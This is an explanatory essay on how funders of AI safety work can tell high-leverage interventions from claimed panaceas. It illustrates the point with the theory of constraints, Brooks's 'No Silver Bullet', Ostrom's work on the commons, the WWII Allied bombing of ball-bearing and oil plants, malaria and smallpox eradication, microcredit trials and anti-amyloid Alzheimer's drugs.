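# Choosing high-leverage interventions in AI safety and telling them from panaceas

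## What are a lever, a bottleneck and a panacea?

AI safety is the field that tries to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. Funders have limited budgets and researchers have limited time, so both have to choose among many possible interventions. They often hear from grant applicants or colleagues that one intervention matters far more than the rest. Benjamin Todd's *What would actually reduce AI risk* lists several such claims: that the only option is an indefinite international pause in AI development, that the United States must speed up to beat China, that a single national project should replace the race between companies, and that developers should publish every model openly. Much of this advice conflicts, so nobody can follow all of it.

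AI safety work aims to prevent several kinds of harm. People could lose control of AI systems that act on aims their developers never intended. Someone could misuse an AI system, for instance to design a virus deadlier and more contagious than any natural one. A company, a government or a small group could also use AI to gain power that nobody else can check. The interventions that compete for money and people include technical research on making AI systems reliable and on monitoring them, independent testing, safety policies inside companies, national laws, international agreements, and programmes that train people for this work. Todd sorts them into eleven priorities and argues that no single one guarantees a good outcome, though together they could greatly improve the odds. He estimates that thousands of people work on them full-time, while more than 100,000 work to speed AI up. He doesn't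 explain how he reached either figure, but if they are even roughly right, the field has few people to spare for less useful work.

### The basic terms

A *lever* is an intervention that has a large effect on the outcome for the effort it takes. For example, putting a lid on a pan of water takes almost no effort and makes the water boil noticeably sooner.

A *bottleneck* is the input or step that currently limits total output, so improving other steps gains little. In a bakery with five bakers and one small oven, adding a sixth baker does not produce more bread. One common kind of lever is an intervention that relieves a bottleneck.

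*Marginal value* is the good done by the next unit of money or work, not the average over all units so far. A family's ninth smoke alarm adds almost nothing, but the average over all nine still looks respectable because the first may save a life. A funder choosing the next grant needs to know its marginal value, which people commonly try to approximate by scoring causes on importance, tractability and neglectedness. AI safety is still a small field, and *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026. The first few dozen trained researchers may have been very valuable. The value of another hundred cannot be judged from their record, because it depends on whether anyone can employ and supervise the newcomers.

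Inputs are *complements* when each is worth little without the others, like a left and a right shoe, and *substitutes* when more of one makes up for less of another, like a bus and a train to the same town. Bottlenecks arise among complements. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a post by a staff member of the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, claims that dozens of philanthropists hope to deploy tens of billions of dollars over the next several years, but that most of this money is waiting on a tiny number of advisers who can find and vet projects. Coefficient Giving expected to move about $1 billion in AI grants in 2026 from its main funding partner, Good Ventures. If the post's claim is true, another donated dollar does little until someone hires another grantmaker. However, the post was also a job advertisement, so its author had a reason to stress the shortage,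 and a lack of good projects could produce the same backlog.

A *theory of change* is the chain of steps by which an intervention should produce its result. For example, a council that paints a cycle lane to reduce air pollution needs residents to notice the lane, feel safe in it and cycle instead of driving. If any of these steps fails, the lane won't reduce pollution.

A *panacea* is an intervention that people claim will solve a problem on its own, without good evidence that it can. A typical example is a herbal tonic sold as a cure for tiredness from any cause. Because the definition depends on what people claim, an intervention can be both a lever and a panacea. Hand-washing is a lever because it prevents a lot of disease with very little effort, but it would also be a panacea if people claimed it would end infectious disease.

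### Goldratt and Meadows on where to push

The modern use of "bottleneck" in management comes largely from Eliyahu Goldratt, a business consultant who set out his theory of constraints in *The Goal* (1984), a novel about running a factory. A glossary from the textbook publisher McGraw Hill gives his definition of a bottleneck as any resource with less capacity than the demand on it. Stratechi's *Theory of Constraints*, a consultant's guide, quotes the novel's rule that an hour lost at a bottleneck is lost to the entire system, while an hour saved anywhere else is worthless. The guide's writer once took over a company's operations in the week before Black Friday, when more than $500,000 of orders were overdue. Packed boxes were piling up in front of the two computers that printed the shipping labels, so packing faster would only have added to the pile.

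Suppose that 100 orders arrive each day, but the packers can handle 80 and the computers can print 50 labels. Packing and printing both fall short of demand, so both are bottlenecks by Goldratt's definition, but only printing limits how many parcels ship. Doubling printing capacity to 100 raises shipments from 50 to only 80, because packing is then the limit. Once someone relieves a bottleneck, it may stop being one, and buying still more printers would waste money. Goldratt turned this observation into a procedure for finding and relieving constraints.

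Donella Meadows, an environmental scientist who built computer models of the world economy, asked more broadly in her essay "Leverage Points" (1999) where a small push can produce a large change in a complex system, such as a city or an economy. She ranked twelve kinds of place to intervene. At the bottom she put numbers such as tax rates, subsidies and standards, which in her view get nearly all the political attention but seldom change how a system behaves. She put who has access to what information sixth from the top. To illustrate it, she told a story about identical Dutch houses, some with the electricity meter in the basement and others with it in the front hall. Households with the meter in the hall, where they saw it every day, used about 30 per cent less electricity. She put the mindset that gives rise to a system's goals and rules second from the top.

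Meadows warned readers against treating the list as a recipe. She called it a work in progress, said every entry had exceptions that could move it up or down, and added that people who find a leverage point often push it in the wrong direction. She based the ranking on her experience with models, not on a measured comparison of interventions. She also observed that systems resist change most strongly at the places near the top of the list, which makes it harder to use for choosing projects. A lever, as defined above, has a large effect relative to the work it takes. Changing a society's mindset would have enormous effects, but it may not be a lever if it also takes enormous effort, so moving an electricity meter is a better candidate.

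### Brooks and the missing silver bullet

The best-known argument against expecting a single decisive improvement comes from software engineering. In *No Silver Bullet*, Fred Brooks (1986) predicted that no single development in technology or management would by itself bring a tenfold improvement in software productivity, reliability or simplicity within a decade. He divided the difficulties of programming into essential and accidental ones. Essential difficulties are part of the problem itself, which is to decide exactly what a program should do and design the interlocking concepts that will do it. Accidental difficulties come from the tools of the day, such as slow machines and awkward programming languages.

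Brooks's main argument is arithmetic. The time a project takes is the sum of the times its tasks take. If a share *a* of that time goes on accidental difficulties, eliminating them leaves 1 − *a* of the work and raises productivity by a factor of 1/(1 − *a*). If *a* is one half, the best possible tool doubles productivity. A tenfold gain requires *a* to be at least nine-tenths, and Brooks doubted that programmers in 1986 still spent close to that much of their effort on accidents. The same reasoning applies in any field where efforts add up, because a remedy cannot remove more of the problem than the part it acts on.

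Brooks acknowledged that large single gains had occurred. He reported that most observers credited high-level programming languages, which let people write programs in terms closer to their own concepts than to the machine's circuits, with at least a fivefold gain. By his formula, a fivefold gain means that at least four-fifths of the time spent under the old way of working had gone to labour that the new languages removed. The gain was possible because the accidental share had been so large, and it could not be repeated. For the same reason, Brooks expected a smaller gain from Ada, a much-praised language of the 1980s. Time-sharing, another past success, had cut the wait for a computer's response, but that benefit ends at about a tenth of a second, below which people stop noticing the delay.

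The argument is weakest in its premises. It depends on the estimate of *a*, which Brooks supported with experience but no measurements, and on the assumption that a new tool will leave the essential work alone. His limit would not apply to a tool that also took over part of the design. Brooks himself thought the most radical remedy available was to buy finished software, which avoids the design work altogether. The programmer Brad Cox, who circulated a copy of Brooks's essay, noted on it that he had written a book and founded a company because he disagreed with its main conclusion. Brooks insisted that scepticism was not pessimism, and he expected a disciplined effort across many innovations to deliver the tenfold improvement that no single one would.

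Brooks's model adds up the time each task takes, so halving the time of a minor task still saves a little. But in Goldratt's model of a production line, speeding up anything except the bottleneck does not increase output. Whether a funder should pay for modest improvements to every task therefore depends on which model fits the problem.

### Ostrom's case against panaceas

Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who studied how communities manage fisheries, forests and water, found that neither picture was enough, because the effect of one factor often depends on which others are present. *Going beyond panaceas* (Ostrom, Janssen and Anderies, 2007) defines a panacea in environmental policy as a blueprint for one type of governance (such as state ownership, privatisation or community property) that people apply to every environmental problem. This definition is narrower than the general one above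 but describes the same fault.

*A diagnostic approach for going beyond panaceas* (Ostrom, 2007) starts with Garrett Hardin's "The Tragedy of the Commons" (1968), which describes a pasture open to all. Each herder gains immediately by adding an animal, while the damage from overgrazing comes later, so the pasture is ruined. Ostrom showed that this conclusion depends on five assumptions: a limited pasture, no rules for its use, animals that their owners can sell, enough herders to exhaust the grass, and herders who each decide alone, for short-term gain. Hardin's prediction comes true where similar conditions hold. For example, fishing fleets that roam from coast to coast deplete one stock and then move on to the next.

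Maine's lobster fishery faced different conditions, and its stock recovered after crashing in the 1920s and 1930s. By 2000, the state's annual lobster sales were $186.1 million. No single measure explains the recovery. Maine had outlawed catching egg-bearing females in the 1870s, but many fishers scrubbed off the eggs and sold the lobsters anyway. The state then began buying egg-bearing females from dealers and having wardens punch a hole in their tails, so that it could prosecute anyone who sold a marked one. In 1948 it replaced the hole with a V-shaped notch that lasts through two or three moults. Soon afterwards, fishers began notching egg-bearing females themselves and throwing back any that others had notched, and they enforced the custom by destroying offenders' traps. The custom works because lobsters survive being thrown back, most of them do not migrate to distant harbours, and the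 fishers' families have lived beside one another for generations.

Local self-government was one factor, but it is no panacea either. Fishers on the same coast were equally free to make their own rules for green sea urchins, but in the 1980s outsiders with no shared customs depleted the urchins to supply the export market before local people took much notice.

Ostrom proposed diagnosing each case instead of applying a blueprint. She listed about fifty variables, covering the resource, its users, their rules and the wider setting, from which an investigator picks the ones that matter in a given case. Ostrom and Cox (2010) developed the method further in *Moving beyond panaceas*. A list this long makes it easier for a funder to explain a success than to predict one, and a single history such as Maine's cannot show which ingredients were necessary. Ostrom's evidence on this came partly from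 computer simulations, in which fishers seldom developed territories unless they could cut one another's traps and remember past dealings. *Ten facts about land systems for sustainability* applies her broader warning against panaceas to land policy, giving the example of intensive farming, which spares wild habitat in some places and sets off rebound effects in others.

### Two opposite errors

People can wrongly believe that one intervention is decisive. Maine's first lobster law shows how this usually happens. A step in its theory of change failed because fishers could remove the evidence, and the law stood for decades without protecting the stock. Such a mistake wastes the money and work that went into the favoured measure. It can do more harm by leading people to neglect other solutions, because they think the problem is solved. In most fields they discover the failure and try again,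 but they may not get that chance with AI if Todd is right that losing control of a powerful enough system is a mistake people can make only once.

The opposite error is to dismiss a real lever because it sounds too simple. Ostrom's own paper describes laboratory versions of Hardin's pasture in which participants who decide separately and anonymously take far too much from the common pool. When the experimenters let them talk face to face between rounds, they harvest at close to the best possible rate, although standard game theory predicts that talking will make no difference. Researchers have found this repeatedly. This doesn't show that conversation would restrain a fishing fleet whose crews never meet. But a policymaker who rejected every one-step remedy on principle would have rejected this one, and would also have rejected high-level programming languages, which multiplied programmers'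 output by five.

Spreading effort evenly doesn't remove the risk of choosing badly. If a funder divides $10 million equally among five complementary inputs and only one is the bottleneck, $8 million goes where it can do little for now. That loss is harder to see than the loss from a failed panacea, since nobody investigates a harm that a better grant would have prevented. Calling an intervention a panacea also doesn't show that it is one. Arthur Harris, who led Britain's bomber force in the Second World War, dismissed both ball-bearing factories and oil plants as "panacea targets", but he was right only about the ball-bearing factories.

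## Why did bombing ball-bearing plants fail when bombing oil plants worked?

From 1943, British and American bombers worked together to cripple the German war economy, but their commanders disagreed about what to bomb. Some favoured selective attack, destroying as much as possible of a few industries that the rest of the economy depended on. Others favoured general attack, bombing whole cities until industry and morale gave way. The Americans bombed by day and chose selective attack. Harris believed in general attack, and his British crews flew mostly at night, when they could seldom find an individual factory. Planners chose ball bearings and oil as selective targets for much the same reasons, but only the oil campaign worked.

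American investigators followed the advancing armies into Germany to study the effects of the bombing. They inspected several hundred plants, cities and areas, questioned thousands of Germans and searched for war records. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Summary Report (European War)* (1945) presents their main findings and is the source of most of the production figures below.

### Choosing the targets

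In March 1943 the Committee of Operations Analysts, an American group that advised on targets, argued that severe damage to a few essential industries was worth more than slight damage to many. Ball bearings seemed an ideal target. They let shafts turn with little friction, so makers of engines, vehicles and machine tools needed them, and about half of Germany's supply came from plants around one town, Schweinfurt. The planners expected that destroying a handful of factories would deprive thousands of others of bearings. They chose carefully. The CIA's *Beginnings of Air Targeting* describes a London intelligence unit whose staff studied targets building by building and recorded the markings on a pile of German ball bearings.

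Harris thought the whole approach was wrong. *The Strategic Air Offensive Against Germany 1939-1945* (Webster and Frankland, 1961), the British official history, quotes the letter he wrote in December 1943 when the Air Staff asked him to bomb Schweinfurt. He estimated that destroying the town would take six or seven full-scale attacks and predicted that it would make little difference, because the Germans must already have dispersed such a vital industry. He also listed earlier targets recommended by "panacea mongers". Bombers had breached the Möhne dam, with no effect on Germany that he could see. They had wrecked a molybdenum mine at Knaben in Norway, and the Germans had switched to another material. Bomber Command had spent most of a year attacking synthetic oil plants, and the Germans had then fought a huge war of movement in Russia. He suspected that German sources had planted many of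 these ideas to draw bombers away from the cities.

Harris was arguing from track record, which was reasonable for a commander with no independent source of intelligence, but the record was less damning than he made it sound. Webster and Frankland point out that the Ministry of Economic Warfare, which advised the Air Staff on the German economy, had never made the claim about the Möhne dam that Harris mocked. The early oil raids failed because crews could not find the plants often enough at night. Those failures were a good reason to doubt that crews could hit an oil plant, but they were not evidence that Germany could manage without oil.

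Charles Portal, the head of the Royal Air Force, replied that the war would already be over if a quarter of the bombs dropped on Germany had hit any one of several industries, including oil and ball bearings. All of the bombs had not been enough to win the war, so he was claiming that a ton of bombs on a key industry was more than four times as effective as a ton on a city. He admitted that nobody had been able to bomb so accurately, which left the claim untested. In January 1944 the Air Staff twice ordered Harris to attack Schweinfurt, and he finally did so on 24 February.

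Harris also had a favourite target, Berlin. In November 1943 he wrote that the Allies would lose 400 to 500 aircraft wrecking the city, but that it would "cost Germany the war". Bomber Command attacked Berlin through the winter, lost aircraft at a rising rate and had to turn to other targets with the city far from destroyed. The Survey found that British raids on cities before autumn 1944 did not substantially affect German war production. However, Webster and Frankland judge that selective bombing achieved even less than city bombing up to March 1944, so Harris had some grounds for preferring city bombing at the time.

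### The attack on ball bearings

On 17 August 1943, the Americans sent 200 bombers to attack Schweinfurt and lost 36. In September the town's ball-bearing plants produced 35 per cent of what they had made before the raid. They normally supplied half of Germany's bearings, so national output would have fallen by about a third, assuming the other plants' output stayed the same.

The Americans returned on 14 October with 228 bombers. Schweinfurt lay beyond the range of their escort fighters, and they lost 62 bombers, or 27 per cent of the force. Another 138 came home damaged. At that loss rate, a force with no replacements would be down to 28 per cent of its strength after four raids. The Americans suspended deep raids without escorts and did not attack Schweinfurt again for four months.

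The Germans used the time to give one official unlimited priority to requisition workers and materials, begin spreading the industry across more sites, and redesign equipment to take other types of bearing. They also drew on their large stocks and could reuse much of the machinery, which had survived better than the buildings. The February 1944 attack was far larger, with 266 American bombers by day and 734 British aircraft setting out that night, and more attacks followed. Even so, production was back at its old level by the autumn.

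The campaign used about 12,000 tons of bombs, half of 1 per cent of the tonnage dropped in the air war. The Survey found no evidence that the campaign had any measurable effect on essential war production. Webster and Frankland agree that Germany got through the crisis almost exactly as Harris had predicted, but add that the raids greatly worried those responsible for aircraft production.

### The attack on oil

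Before the Americans could mount a sustained campaign against oil, they had to weaken the German fighter force. The P-51, a fighter that could escort bombers deep into Germany, became available in December 1943. In February 1944 the Americans used it to protect large raids on aircraft factories. These raids did little lasting damage to production, and the German air force accepted more aircraft in March than in January. But the escorts fought the German fighters defending the factories, and Germany lost experienced pilots faster than it could replace them. The raids weakened the fighter force through these losses rather than through the fall in aircraft production that the planners had expected. By spring, American bombers could return to a distant target as often as the weather and their other duties allowed.

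The Allies turned to oil on 12 May 1944. Wells in Germany and Austria met perhaps a tenth of Germany's needs, according to Maxwell Air Force Base's *WWII Allied ‘Oil Plan’ devastates German POL production*. The main source of fuel was 13 synthetic plants. Together with three small, newer plants, they also made all of Germany's aviation gasoline. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey found that the synthetic plants were producing an average of 316,000 tons a month when the attacks began. Their output fell to 107,000 tons in June and 17,000 in September, while aviation gasoline production fell from 175,000 tons in April to 5,000 in September.

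The largest plant, Leuna, shows how much persistence this took. The first raid stopped production, but several thousand workers had the plant partly running again in about ten days. A second raid on 28 May stopped it for less than a week, and by early July it had reached 75 per cent of capacity. It recovered to 53 per cent after the next raid and to 35 per cent after the one following. Further attacks kept it shut from late July until mid-October. The Allies attacked Leuna 22 times and held it to an average of 9 per cent of capacity. They dropped 18,328 tons of bombs on it, one and a half times what they dropped on the entire ball-bearing industry.

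The German armed forces soon felt the shortage. From May, Germany used more oil than it produced, and within six months its stocks were almost gone. The air force cut the time for running in new aircraft engines from two hours to half an hour and gave its trainee pilots even less flying time. German fighter production reached its wartime peak in September 1944, but only a minority of the new aircraft appeared in combat. The Survey could not establish what had happened to the rest, though it thought lack of fuel or pilots might have grounded some. When the German army attacked in the Ardennes in December, it did not have enough fuel for the operation and counted on capturing Allied supplies. It failed to capture them, and many tank units had to stop fighting when they ran out of fuel. Early in 1945 the Germans massed 1,200 tanks at Baranov, on the Vistula, to stop the Soviet advance, but the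 tanks had no fuel to move and Soviet forces overran them.

The attacks also reduced Germany's supplies of explosives and rubber. The oil plants supplied most of the country's synthetic nitrogen, which is essential for explosives, and monthly nitrogen output fell from about 75,000 tons to 20,000 during 1944. Munitions makers had to stretch the explosive in their shells with rock salt. Synthetic rubber production, which depended on gas and hydrogen from the oil plants, had fallen to about a sixth of its peak by the end of the year.

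### What differed between the two campaigns

| | Ball bearings | Synthetic oil |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration | About half of output near one town | 13 main plants in different places |
| Stocks | Large enough to help cover the gap | Nearly gone within six months |
| Substitutes | Other types of bearing, after redesign | Romanian and Hungarian oil, until the Soviet army took Romania in August 1944 |
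| Dispersal | Under way soon after the first raids | Incomplete when the war ended |
| Repair | Full recovery by autumn 1944 | Partial production often within days |
| Attackers' return | Four-month gap after the second raid | Often within weeks |
| Knowledge of results | Photographs and reports of German anxiety | Photographs and decrypted messages |

Ball-bearing production was more concentrated than oil production, so concentration, which drew planners to Schweinfurt, cannot explain why bombing oil plants worked better. The initial damage cannot explain it either, because the oil plants were producing 34 per cent of their earlier output in June 1944, almost the same proportion as the Schweinfurt plants in September 1943. Slow repairs do not explain it, since the Germans had Leuna running again within days.

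How soon the bombers came back mattered more. Suppose that each raid stops a plant completely and that output then climbs steadily back to normal over 60 days. Output averages only 10 per cent of normal if the bombers return every 12 days, but 75 per cent if they return every 120 days. The US official history, *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, records that German oil production recovered significantly when the oil campaign lapsed for a month while the bombers supported ground troops.

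Stocks gave the managers of the German bearing industry more time to reorganise than their counterparts in oil had. If output falls by a third and consumption stays the same, a stock worth two months' consumption lasts for six months. If output falls by nine-tenths, the same stock is gone in little more than two months. Reorganising was also easier for the bearing managers, because they could move machine tools into other buildings, whereas a synthetic oil plant was a vast complex that was hard to break up.

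The two campaigns differed in more than their targets. The Allies dropped more than three times as many bombs on Germany in the second half of 1944 as in the whole of 1943, and they had fighter escorts for the oil raids. The aircraft industry helps a little to separate the effect of the target from the effect of heavier, escorted bombing. In February 1944 and the weeks that followed, escorted American bombers hit every known German aircraft plant, but production still recovered because the Germans divided it among many small units. This suggests that dispersal could defeat even a strong attack. However, the bombers then moved on to French railways, so the aircraft industry never faced the kind of repeated bombing that the Leuna oil plant did.

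The attackers also had to judge their results from a distance. The damaged roofs they saw in photographs were a poor proxy (a measurable stand-in for the outcome that matters) because the machines underneath often still worked. This led British analysts to overestimate the losses from the first raids on the Krupp armaments works in Essen. The Germans also had reason to mislead them. When the New York Times reported that bombing had halved production in the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region, Hitler ordered his officials not to contradict it. The Survey found that the British attack on Ruhr steel in 1943 had reduced output by about a tenth.

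The Allies had better information about oil. According to Fandom's *Oil campaign of World War II*, a volunteer-written encyclopedia article, decrypted German messages confirmed that the May raids had done damage, which gave commanders a reason to continue. Still, according to *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, the air commanders did not realise in January 1945 how close the German war economy was to collapse.

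### A wrong target or too little effort?

A failed attack may mean that the target was wrong or that the attackers did too little. Haywood Hansell, who helped write the American bombing plans, argues in *Execution and Evaluation*, a chapter of his memoir, that ball bearings were the right target. He thinks the bombs were too light to wreck heavy machinery and the raids were too far apart. He reports that after the August raid on Schweinfurt, Germany nearly ran out of bearings before production there began to recover, and that some factories were sending motorcycle messengers there to fetch bearings by the case.

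Hansell was defending plans he had helped to write, and his best witness is Albert Speer, the German armaments minister. Speer said after the war that continuous attacks on bearings would have critically weakened armaments production after two months and stopped it completely after four. He knew the industry better than any Allied analyst, but he had been wrong about a similar question before. After the British burned much of Hamburg in the summer of 1943, he thought that six more attacks on that scale might finish Germany, a view he later qualified because Hamburg had recovered so quickly. Nobody can check his forecast about bearings, and in making it he may also have underestimated what German managers would do under pressure.

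The Survey's finding is not conclusive. It covers a campaign that used half of 1 per cent of the bombs, and the Survey says that a target which gave poor results in 1943 might have given better ones in 1944, when attacks were much heavier and probably more accurate. In June 1944, American planners still ranked bearings second among targets, after oil, according to *The Army Air Forces in World War II*.

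Bearings were probably a real weak point for a few months in 1943, when the Allies could not exploit it, and the opportunity had largely gone by the time they could. Hansell explains that the planners decided to strike before they had long-range escorts because they feared that Germany would notice the weakness and disperse the industry. Their raids then prompted Germany to do so. A weak first attempt can therefore do more harm than waiting, at least when an opponent can adapt. However, waiting until 1944 would have given the Germans more time to notice the weakness themselves.

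Harris was right that bombing Schweinfurt would not cripple German production, but he was wrong to expect the same of oil. On 12 December 1944 he wrote to Portal, citing an estimate that destroying the oil plants in the western theatre and keeping them out of action would take 56,000 sorties and 226,000 tons of bombs. The estimate was high, at nearly half the tonnage that the Allies dropped on Germany in the second half of 1944, but not absurd given how much it took to suppress Leuna. His mistake was to doubt that the result was worth the effort when synthetic oil production had already collapsed. Portal replied on 22 December that attacks on oil were already yielding results, and said he was disappointed that Harris could not put his heart into them. Harris insisted that he attacked oil whenever he could. The historian Tami Biddle, interviewed in *Arthur Harris*, treats it as an open question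 how much sooner the war might have ended with better weather or a commander less inclined to bomb cities.

### Oil was not the whole answer

Bombing oil plants was a high-leverage intervention, but it did not defeat Germany by itself. The Survey called the attack on transport the decisive blow to the German economy. The number of railway freight wagons loaded each week fell from about 900,000 in August 1944 to 214,000 in early March 1945, and most of German industry could not get coal. By Hansell's figures, transport received 32 per cent of the bombs and oil 13 per cent. Allied and Soviet armies were invading at the same time, so nobody can say exactly how much each campaign contributed.

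Later writers have corrected some of the early claims. The Survey's summary repeated German estimates that the Hamburg raids killed between 60,000 and 100,000 people, while Webster and Frankland put the total at probably nearer 50,000. Hansell gives different figures for synthetic fuel, but they still amount to a drop of more than 90%, from 380,000 tons a month to 27,000. He also rejects the economist John Kenneth Galbraith's claim that German industry had thrived on bombing. Output tripled between 1942 and mid-1944, but Hansell points out that most of the bombs fell later and that production then plunged.

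Air warfare was still changing quickly when the war ended, and the Survey warned against assuming that what had worked or failed in Europe would do the same elsewhere. It did draw several lessons from Europe, including that no single attack had put an indispensable industry permanently out of action, so the bombers had to keep going back.

The planners may also have passed over a better target, electric power. The Committee of Operations Analysts dropped it from the list of main targets, and the Allies never attacked it systematically, partly because they believed Germany could make up losses in one region with power from another. The Survey concluded that this belief was wrong. The power system was under strain from the start of the war, and destroying 45 large power stations would have removed almost 40 per cent of its capacity. Secret minutes from the German planning committee show that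 officials discussed their fear that the Allies would discover this weakness.

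## How have single-target strategies fared in medicine and development?

Two bombing campaigns in one war cannot show how often single-target strategies succeed. Medicine and development offer more cases, and the evidence is often better because researchers in both fields run randomised trials. They choose at random who receives a treatment, so a large difference afterwards between people who received it and people who didn't is probably due to the treatment.

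### Malaria and smallpox

The World Health Organization tried to eradicate two diseases in the same period, each mainly with one tool. In 1955 its member states approved a campaign against malaria that relied on the insecticide DDT, but in 1969 they accepted that many countries could not eliminate the disease any time soon. In 1959 they resolved to eradicate smallpox with a vaccine, and the last natural case occurred in 1977.

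There were good reasons to think DDT would be decisive against malaria. Nájera, González-Silva and Alonso (2011) report in *Some Lessons for the Future from the Global Malaria Eradication Programme (1955–1969)* that health workers had to respray household walls every week with older insecticides but only once or twice a year with DDT, so they could protect large rural areas. Several early national programmes stopped transmission, and malaria did not always return when the spraying ended.

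George Macdonald's mathematical model of malaria added to the confidence in spraying. A mosquito that bites an infected person cannot spread malaria until the parasite has developed inside it. If this takes ten days and a mosquito has a 90 per cent chance of surviving each day, about 35 per cent of mosquitoes live long enough to spread the disease (0.9 to the power of ten). If spraying cuts the daily chance of survival to 70 per cent, only about 3 per cent do. Halving the number of mosquitoes by draining marshes only halves the number that can spread the disease.

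The calculation holds only while mosquitoes keep resting on sprayed walls and dying there. Greek mosquitoes had begun to resist DDT by 1951. Supporters of the campaign took this as a reason to hurry, before their best insecticide stopped working. American planners had similarly hurried to bomb Schweinfurt before Germany could disperse its factories. By the mid-1960s researchers had confirmed that mosquitoes in southern Mexico were avoiding the insecticide. Some strains of the malaria parasite had also become resistant to the drug chloroquine by 1960.

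The organisers were slow to respond because they assumed they already knew everything they needed to. They abandoned marsh drainage and other older measures, and at first considered even antimalarial drugs unnecessary. International money went only to countries that accepted WHO's goal and methods. The organisers also preferred to train new staff, because experienced malaria specialists might change the plan to suit local conditions. In Sri Lanka, which had been a model for training, malaria worsened for four years without any reaction from the surveillance system, and an epidemic followed in 1968–69.

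They also had no plan for tropical Africa, as critics pointed out in 1955. Sub-Saharan Africa had about 90 per cent of the world's malaria cases and deaths, according to *Malaria eradication in Mexico*, but the "global" campaign largely left it out. The campaign also depended heavily on the United States, which provided more than 85 per cent of WHO's special malaria fund until it stopped contributing in 1963.

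The campaign still did much good. *Short History of Malaria and Its Eradication in Italy* reports that Brazil's cases fell from 6 million to 37,000, and *The Global Health System* credits the campaign with considerable success in 25 countries. Most of these countries were relatively rich or were islands, and the rest had good health services and seasonal malaria. Where countries did eliminate malaria, elimination has been unexpectedly stable, according to *A sticky situation*. DDT was a high-leverage intervention in such places, but WHO treated it as a panacea by expecting it to work nearly everywhere.

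*Smallpox in the Post-Eradication Era* explains why smallpox was an easier target than malaria. The virus infects only humans, so it could not survive in animals and return. It does not persist unnoticed in the body, and health workers could easily recognise its symptoms. One dose of vaccine gave long-lasting protection and caused a visible skin reaction, so even untrained staff could check that it had worked. The main human malaria parasites also have no important animal host apart from mosquitoes, but malaria had none of the other advantages. People can carry the parasite while feeling well, infection does not give lasting immunity, and no vaccine existed.

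However, a good vaccine was not enough, and progress was slow until WHO began an intensified programme in 1967. Its staff trained health workers to find new cases, isolated the patients, and then vaccinated and quarantined their close contacts. This method, called ring vaccination, works only if people can see who is ill. Nájera and colleagues add that the programme's designers had learned from the malaria campaign. They gave countries principles to adapt rather than directives, fitted the work into existing health services and kept doing research.

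Two campaigns cannot show how much of the difference was due to biology and how much to organisation. Biology probably set the limits. Rinderpest, a cattle disease, is the only disease besides smallpox that people have eradicated, and *Towards the endgame and beyond* notes that both had vaccines that didn't need refrigeration. But the smallpox vaccine had the same biological advantages during the eight slow years, so organisation must have mattered too.

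### Successive remedies for poverty

In *The Elusive Quest for Growth* (2001), longtime World Bank economist William Easterly described a series of single remedies for poverty. Donors turned first to aid for investment, then to schooling, population control, loans tied to policy reforms and finally debt relief. Easterly argued that none produced the growth its supporters had promised.

Supporters of investment aid reasoned that if a country needs $4 of new machinery and buildings to raise its annual output by $1, it must invest 20 per cent of its income to grow by 5 per cent a year. If it saves only 10 per cent, aid can fill the "financing gap" of the other 10 per cent. Easterly calculated that if this had worked in Zambia, income per person would have reached about $20,000 by the 1990s. It was actually about $600. The theory failed because aid often didn't become investment, and investment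 often didn't produce growth.

Easterly's "The Lost Decades" (2001) found that income per person in the typical developing country grew by 2.5 per cent a year between 1960 and 1979 but not at all between 1980 and 1998, the period of reform loans, although policies had generally improved. This doesn't prove that the reforms were useless. Easterly suggested that higher interest rates and slower growth in rich countries might have held poorer ones back. Comparing countries before and after a reform cannot show how they would have done without it, and donors often lend to countries that are already in trouble. Easterly's explanation was that the remedies ignored people's incentives, but that is also a broad claim. Economists later devised methods for working out which obstacle limits growth in a particular country.

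Microcredit, small loans to poor people without collateral, is a better test because researchers could randomise it. Muhammad Yunus, who founded Grameen Bank in Bangladesh, shared the 2006 Nobel Peace Prize with the bank. He said that poverty would one day exist only in museums. In 2015 Abhijit Banerjee, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman summarised six randomised trials from Bosnia and Herzegovina, Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Mongolia and Morocco. In Bosnia the researchers offered loans to a random selection of applicants whom the lender would normally have rejected. In the other countries they randomised which villages or neighbourhoods gained access to loans.

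The three economists found modestly positive but not transformative effects. In Hyderabad, India, a lender opened branches in 52 of 104 neighbourhoods. Existing businesses there invested more and earned higher profits, but households did not spend significantly more overall, and the researchers found no significant change in health, education or women's empowerment. In rural Morocco, borrowers earned more from their own farms and businesses but less from casual work, so their total income did not rise.

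These are averages over whole areas, and most people in them did not borrow. In Hyderabad the new branches raised the share of households with a microcredit loan by only 8.4 percentage points. If the average household in those neighbourhoods gained $10 and only the extra borrowers benefited, each of them would have gained about $119. A small average can therefore include a useful gain for a few people, though that gain is harder to measure. Rachael Meager pooled seven microcredit trials in 2019 and found that the average effect was unlikely to be transformative and might be negligible. Households that had run a business before gained more, but their results also varied more. Microcredit's modest benefits may still justify a small subsidy, even though it was a poor candidate for ending poverty.

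### The amyloid hypothesis

According to the amyloid hypothesis, a build-up of the protein amyloid-beta in the brain starts the damage that leads to Alzheimer's disease. The hypothesis had good evidence, since rare inherited mutations that affect how the body makes amyloid cause the disease in middle age. Drug companies therefore tried to reduce amyloid in several ways. They abandoned one vaccine in 2002 after it inflamed some patients' brains, and drugs to block the enzymes that make amyloid also failed. They then concentrated on antibodies that bind to amyloid so the body can clear it.

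Most of the antibodies also failed. Applied Clinical Trials' *Cochrane Review of Anti-Amyloid Alzheimer's Drug Trials Draws Sharp Criticism From Field* (2026) classifies 17 trials by outcome. Twelve tested drugs that missed their main goals. Three tested aducanumab, which failed one of its two pivotal trials and later left the market. The other two tested lecanemab and donanemab, which regulators in the United States and elsewhere have approved.

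The largest lecanemab trial randomly assigned 1,795 people with early Alzheimer's to the drug or a placebo. *Therapeutic Advances in Targeting the Amyloid-β Pathway for Alzheimer’s Disease* reports that the drug cleared about three-quarters of the patients' amyloid. After 18 months, their scores on a scale of memory and everyday functioning had declined 27 per cent less than those of the placebo group. If people decline at a steady rate, a treated patient at 18 months is about where an untreated patient is at 13 months, so the drug delays decline by about five months but does not stop it.

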